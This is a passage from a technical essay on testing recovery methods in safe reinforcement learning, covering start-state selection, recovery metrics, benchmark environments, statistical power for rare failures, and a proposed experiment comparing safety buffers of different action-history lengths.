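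A designer can combine these memories. A delivery robot with slow motors and a contamination rule could use a window for its pending commands, an automaton for the rule, and a recurrent network to estimate the condition of its brakes. The safety critic and the recovery policy need this information as much as the task policy does. Otherwise, the task policy might brake in time because its input includes the pending commands, and then a recovery policy without that input might take over and make the wrong correction.

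## Testing whether recovery works

Ordinary training runs test recovery poorly because a good task policy rarely enters the danger zone and seldom gets far into it. A tester has to put the agent there on purpose and define in advance what counts as getting out. Zhong and colleagues, for example, report that the "recovery" rate rose from 41% with a one-step collision check to 63% with their full shield, but they don't define recovery, so nobody can compare those figures with another method's.

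### The test procedure

1. Before running anything, write down the safe set, the failures, the measures and the methods to compare. This prevents a tester from picking the most flattering measure afterwards.
2. Train the methods and then freeze them, so that nothing changes during the test.
3. Choose start states throughout the danger zone. Take some from an even grid of positions and speeds, and others from recorded runs of the task policy, which indicate where the agent is likely to get into trouble.
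4. Sort the starts into recoverable, hopeless and unresolved.
5. Run every method from every start, and vary only the number of steps that the recovery can use.
6. After the agent returns to the safe set, let the task policy continue for a fixed time.
7. Repeat the test with changed dynamics, delays and sensor noise, and then on the real machine.

A start state must include everything that affects what happens next, such as commands that have not yet reached the motors and the memory of a recurrent network. Setting only the position and speed can create a situation that never occurs in practice. It is often easier to steer the agent into danger with a few scripted actions and then switch on the recovery method.

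The fourth step needs a model. The car from the earlier sections is an example. It acts every half second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in either direction and is in danger within 4.5 m of a wall. The table gives the fewest steps the car needs to get out of danger from each of 16 starting states.

| Speed towards the wall | 1 m away | 2 m away | 3 m away | 4 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
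| 2 m/s | hopeless | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 m/s | hopeless | hopeless | 7 | 7 |
| 4 m/s | hopeless | hopeless | hopeless | hopeless |

Even a perfect method would recover from only nine of the 16 starts, or 56%, which would look mediocre without the sorting. The grid also has no starts where one action is enough, such as a standstill 4.4 m from the wall, so a fair comparison needs some of those.

In small worlds with known probabilities, the exact mode of Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG can identify which starting states allow recovery, because it calculates the lowest achievable risk from each state. For larger systems, a tester can search for a way to recover, with far more computing time than the agent will have. If the search finds none, that starting state is unresolved, because a better search might succeed.

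In the fifth step, the "number of steps" could mean how far ahead the method looks, how many actions it commits to, or how many it stores. A test should vary one of these and hold the others fixed. For the comparison to be fair, the one-step method must be free to act again at every step. All versions also need the same rules for taking and returning control, the same training data, and the same time per decision. Given the same computing time as an eight-step planner, a one-step planner can try many more actions.

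The methods being compared should also share a codebase. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared three implementations of CPO on the same navigation task. Their average costs were 1.10, 1.99 and 2.05 times the limit, so a difference between two codebases can be as large as the effect a tester is looking for.

### What to measure

Let $T_i$ be the number of steps from start $i$ until the agent first reaches the safe set without a failure, and set $T_i=\infty$ if it never does. $N$ is the number of recoverable starts, $m(s_t)$ is the margin at step $t$, and $J$ is the average reward per episode.

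| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery within $k$ steps | $R(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[T_i\le k]$ | near misses, and a quick return to danger |
| Time to recover | median of $T_i$ over all recoverable starts | the slowest half of the recoveries |
| Smallest margin | $\min_{t\ge 1} m(s_t)$ in each run; report the worst 5% of runs | how long the agent stayed that close |
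| Return to danger | share of recovered runs that are back in danger within $w$ steps of the task policy regaining control | runs in which it never regains control |
| Overridden steps | overridden steps divided by all steps | the size of each correction, and overrides that came too late |
| Failures during training | every failure since data collection began | how severe each failure was |
| Failures after training | failed test episodes divided by all test episodes | the failures it took to learn |
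| Reward lost | $J_{\text{reference}}-J_{\text{method}}$ | risks that the reference policy took to earn its reward |

$R(k)$ is most informative when plotted as a curve over $k$. For the nine recoverable starts above, even perfect control gives $R(2)=0$, $R(4)=2/9$, $R(6)=7/9$ and $R(7)=1$, so reporting only $R(2)$ would make every method appear to fail.

Averaging recovery time over only the successful attempts can make the worse method look better. Suppose method A recovers from 50 of 100 starts in two steps each and fails on the rest. Method B matches it on those 50 and also recovers from 40 harder starts in eight steps each. A's average is 2 steps and B's is about 4.7, although B is better. The median over all starts avoids this problem, as long as failed attempts count as infinitely long.

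Ray and colleagues recommend measuring failures during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. It covers all of the agent's real experience, not just separate test runs. For a recovery method, that should include the deliberate crashes used to train a safety critic and the falls that occurred while the recovery policy was learning.

The cleanest way to measure lost reward is to compare methods with about the same failure rate, because an unprotected policy may earn more by taking risky shortcuts past obstacles. Recovery regret instead measures the loss per override, but it requires the best achievable values, which are rarely known outside small environments.

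### Agents that are safe because they do nothing

An agent can avoid most failures by standing still, as the shielded Hopper did. In one of Ji and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk to a series of goals. Two of the safe learning algorithms had a cost and a reward of 0.00, on a scale where plain PPO scores a reward of 1, which is consistent with a robot that hardly moves. CPO scored a reward of 0.30 with half the permitted cost, so it was possible to make progress within the cost limit.

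A shield can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues tested a version of their system that picks at random among the actions the shield allows. It collided in 7% of episodes, compared with 9% for a learned ranking of actions without a shield. But it got stuck in 22% of episodes and completed only 31% of its tasks, while the learned ranking completed 59%.

If the safe set includes standing still near a shelf, a shield that always brakes would count as returning to the safe set and score well on every safety measure in the table. A tester can expose this problem by adding a baseline that always stops, and by reporting completed tasks and stuck episodes alongside failures.

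### Test environments

Many benchmarks count unsafe steps and let the episode continue after a failure. Safety Gym marks each step as safe (0) or unsafe (1), and the robot keeps getting new goals until time runs out, according to the documentation of ALF, a learning library that includes these tasks. A robot can therefore drive through a hazard for ten unsafe steps and then continue the episode.

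Cost limits allow some violations. Ji and colleagues use a limit of 25 per episode, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses 20. A cost of 20 may come from one long crossing or from 20 brief touches, which require very different recoveries.

A tester can treat the hazard as the danger zone. Recovery then means leaving the hazard, cost measures the time spent in danger, and something else, such as hitting a pillar, must count as failure. Alternatively, the tester can treat the hazard itself as the failure, draw a danger zone around it, and end the attempt at the first cost. Hsu and colleagues did this when they modified Safety Gym for their buffer. Results from the two set-ups are not comparable.

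In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested several methods on two simulated driving tasks with a cost of 0 or 1 per step. They removed Recovery RL's assumption that a violation ends the episode, because agents could not learn to drive well under it. The safety critic's equation still leaves out everything after the first violation, so it no longer matches the task exactly.

In the speed-limit task, Recovery RL exceeded the limit for 187 steps per episode, compared with 76 for the one-step safety layer. In traffic, the costs were 14.2 for Recovery RL and 12.9 for the safety layer. The learned recovery policy was no safer than one-step correction in either task, although it completed slightly more drives in traffic (78% against 73%). This is weak evidence against longer recoveries because the methods used different cost thresholds, Recovery RL had no pretraining, and braking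 one step at a time is often enough to correct speeding.

| Environment | Effect of a violation | What it can show about recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | cost per step, episode continues | escapes from hazards in layouts that change every episode |
| Safety-Gymnasium | cost reported separately from the end of the episode | the same, with more robots, harder obstacles and camera input |
| safe-control-gym | the tester should state whether it ends the episode | recovery with known equations and repeatable disturbances |
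| SafeRL-Kit | cost per step, episode continues | slowing down, and driving in dense traffic |
| MASA-Safe-RL | depends on the type of constraint | exact sorting of starts in small worlds, and rules with deadlines |

Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* page describes Safety Gym as an archive with no updates expected. Its successor is Safety-Gymnasium, but Safety CLI's *Safety-gymnasium* page lists a release from August 2023 as the latest, and the instructions on Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium* page still exclude Python 3.11. In the example in Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, the program starts a new episode only when the old one has terminated or run out of time, regardless of the cost signal. A tester who wants a failure to end the episode has to add that rule.

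*safe-control-gym* (2021) provides a cart-pole and two simple quadrotors. A program can request their equations and constraints, which helps with sorting the starting states. The framework can also test every method under the same disturbances to commands, sensor readings and inertia. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists it among the most widely used frameworks.

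In *MASA-Safe-RL*, Goodall, Adalat and colleagues (2025) describe their library as very early-stage. It supports cost limits, limits on probability, and rules about the order of events. When an agent breaks an ordering rule, the automaton that tracks the rule stays in its violation state, so recovery has to happen before the violation. One of the library's tutorials, listed in MASA's *Constraints* (2025), runs the same scripted actions under different constraints, which is a useful check on how far a result depends on the definition of safety.

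### How much a test can prove

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a recovery policy has no failures in 300 attempts, its failure rate could still be about 1%. After 30 attempts without a failure, the rate could be 9.5%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. The attempts also have to be independent. If neither the policy nor the simulator has any randomness, running 30 attempts from each of ten starting points gives at most ten different results.

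Comparing two safe methods takes even more attempts. If one method fails zero times in 300 attempts and another fails three times in 300, that is not convincing evidence that the first is safer, because equally safe methods would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. Reliably telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.1% takes more than 1,000 attempts with each method.

All these attempts may come from a single trained agent. They then measure that agent well but give little information about the training method, which might produce a much worse agent the next time. To judge the method, a tester has to train several agents with different random seeds. Using three seeds is still common. Ji and colleagues used three to compare implementations, as did FSRL's *Benchmarks*, the published results of another safe learning library.

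For each number of seeds, the table's second column gives the smallest p-value that a two-sided rank test can produce. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. The third column assumes that recovery rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Seeds per method | Smallest possible p-value | Difference that a t-test detects 80% of the time | Possible share of bad training runs if none occurred |
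|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 15 points | 63% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 10 points | 45% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 7 points | 26% |

With three seeds per method, a rank test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. Three seeds are enough to detect a drop in failures from 50% to 5%, but not an improvement of a few points. Even if ten training runs all go well, the method could still go wrong in one run out of four.

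Goodall and Belardinelli averaged results over the last 100 training episodes of each of their ten runs. In media streaming, their exact method had a safety rate of 95.1%, with a stated uncertainty of 0.9 points. The target was 96%, so it is unclear whether the agent met it.

Zhong and colleagues report a success rate of 62%, with a 95% interval of about 3.9 points either way. They calculated the interval as if the 600 episodes were independent, although the episodes come from only three seeds. Adding the shield to the learned ranking raised success by 3 points, which they report as not significant.

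Recovery methods can be compared on paired episodes, where both methods face the same start and the same random events. Suppose a one-step method recovers from 255 of 300 starts and a multi-step method from 270. A test that treats these as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.06. But if the methods' outcomes differ on only 25 starts, and the multi-step method recovers from 20 of those, a paired test gives 0.004. Pairing removes the variation between easy and hard starts, but additional training runs are still needed.

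### Changed dynamics, noise and hardware

Each change to the dynamics requires sorting the starts again by whether they are recoverable. If the car's brakes and motor weaken from 2 to 1 m/s², only six of the 16 starts remain recoverable. The success rate of a method that rescues the car whenever possible would then drop from 56% to 38% of all starts, even though the method is no worse, so the useful figure is its success rate on the six recoverable starts.

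Changing one condition at a time, such as braking strength, load, delay or noise, shows which conditions a method is sensitive to. Tests should then combine these changes, because delay and unfamiliar conditions can do far more damage together than separately. Some tests should also use conditions absent from the training data.

Noise should affect the agent's readings but not the measurements used to score the test. If the test program scores success from the same noisy distance reading that the agent receives, a reading that is too high counts as a recovery. A simulator can provide the true state for scoring. A real robot needs a second, more accurate measurement, such as one from a camera above the test area.

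Ji and colleagues warn that results from their simulated tasks may not carry over to complex real systems, and computing time is one reason. Zhong and colleagues' system typically took 590 milliseconds per decision on the robot's own computer, compared with 165 milliseconds using a desktop graphics card over a network. The network version missed its deadline in 0.4% of decisions. A comparison with equal computing time therefore has to use the machine that will run the method.

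Hardware tests are too few to prove that failures are rare. Even after thirty recoveries without a failure, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. Hardware tests are more useful for checking the simulator. The tester can start at low speed, with a foam block in place of the wall. If the real car stops within a few centimetres of the predicted point, the thousands of simulated attempts become more credible. If it stops half a metre past that point, the tester should correct the model and rerun the simulations before trying higher speeds.

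### Judging a claim that several steps beat one

- Did the test include recoverable starts from which no single action reaches safety? Without them, the methods may have nothing to disagree about.
- Could the one-step method act again at every step, and did its check account for stopping distance? Beating a bare collision check mostly shows that the check was poor.
- Did both methods have the same trigger, release rule, training data and time per decision?
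- Do the failure counts include pretraining and the training of the recovery policy?
- Did the agent still complete its task, and how often did the recovery method override it?
- How many training runs support the claim, and does the interval for the difference exclude zero?
- Does the advantage survive weaker brakes and a delay?

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have compared safety buffers that store action histories of different lengths. The following experiment would compare them on three tasks. In the first, a robot without momentum moves among fixed traps, where one move is usually enough to recover. The second is the braking car, with speed among the features. The third is the cart-pole from *safe-control-gym*.

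For each of ten seeds, the tester trains one task policy and records one log of successful recoveries, some of them found by a search in the simulator. Every buffer in that run uses the same log:

- Four buffers store the last 1, 2, 4 or 8 actions of each recovery, including every shorter ending.
- A control buffer stores the last eight steps as separate pairs of state and action, and searches again after each action.
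- Two baselines are the original 2021 rules and the task policy without a buffer.

All conditions except the baselines use the same features, danger threshold, distance limit for matches, ranking by smallest margin and release rule. The sequence buffers follow a stored sequence until it ends or the state drifts too far from the recording. If nothing matches, the agent takes the action proposed by the task policy. A buffer of length 8 holds up to eight entries per recovery and a buffer of length 1 holds one, so the tester should repeat the comparison after randomly cutting all buffers to the same number of entries.

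The table of car starts lets us predict how many starts a buffer of each length covers. A buffer of length $L$ contains no state more than $L$ steps from safety. Suppose the log includes the fastest recovery from each of the nine recoverable starts, and only exact matches count. Buffers of length 1 and 2 then cover none of these starts, length 4 covers two, and length 8 covers all nine. A looser matching rule would make these increases in coverage more gradual, and a task policy that brakes by itself would hide them, so one version of the test should use a task policy that only coasts.

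Each agent attempts 300 recoverable starts, grouped by the minimum number of steps needed to recover. An attempt succeeds if the agent reaches the safe set within 16 steps without a failure and stays out of danger for 20 steps after the task policy regains control. The main result is the success rate with length 8 minus the rate with length 1, calculated separately for each seed. If these ten differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for their average extends 3.6 points either way. The tester then repeats the test with brakes at 75% strength and with a one-step delay.

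A second phase trains new task policies from scratch, each starting with an empty buffer, and counts every failure, because a buffer that works well when full may fill too slowly to help.

If length 8 outperforms shorter histories only on starts that need several steps to recover, the limit Hsu and colleagues described is real and longer histories overcome it. If the control buffer does as well as length 8, the gain comes from remembering the earlier steps of a recovery, and replaying whole sequences adds nothing. Length 4 might beat length 8 when the brakes are weak, which would suggest that replay errors outweigh the extra coverage. If all the lengths perform equally well even on the hardest starts, the tester should check how often the buffers supplied an action.
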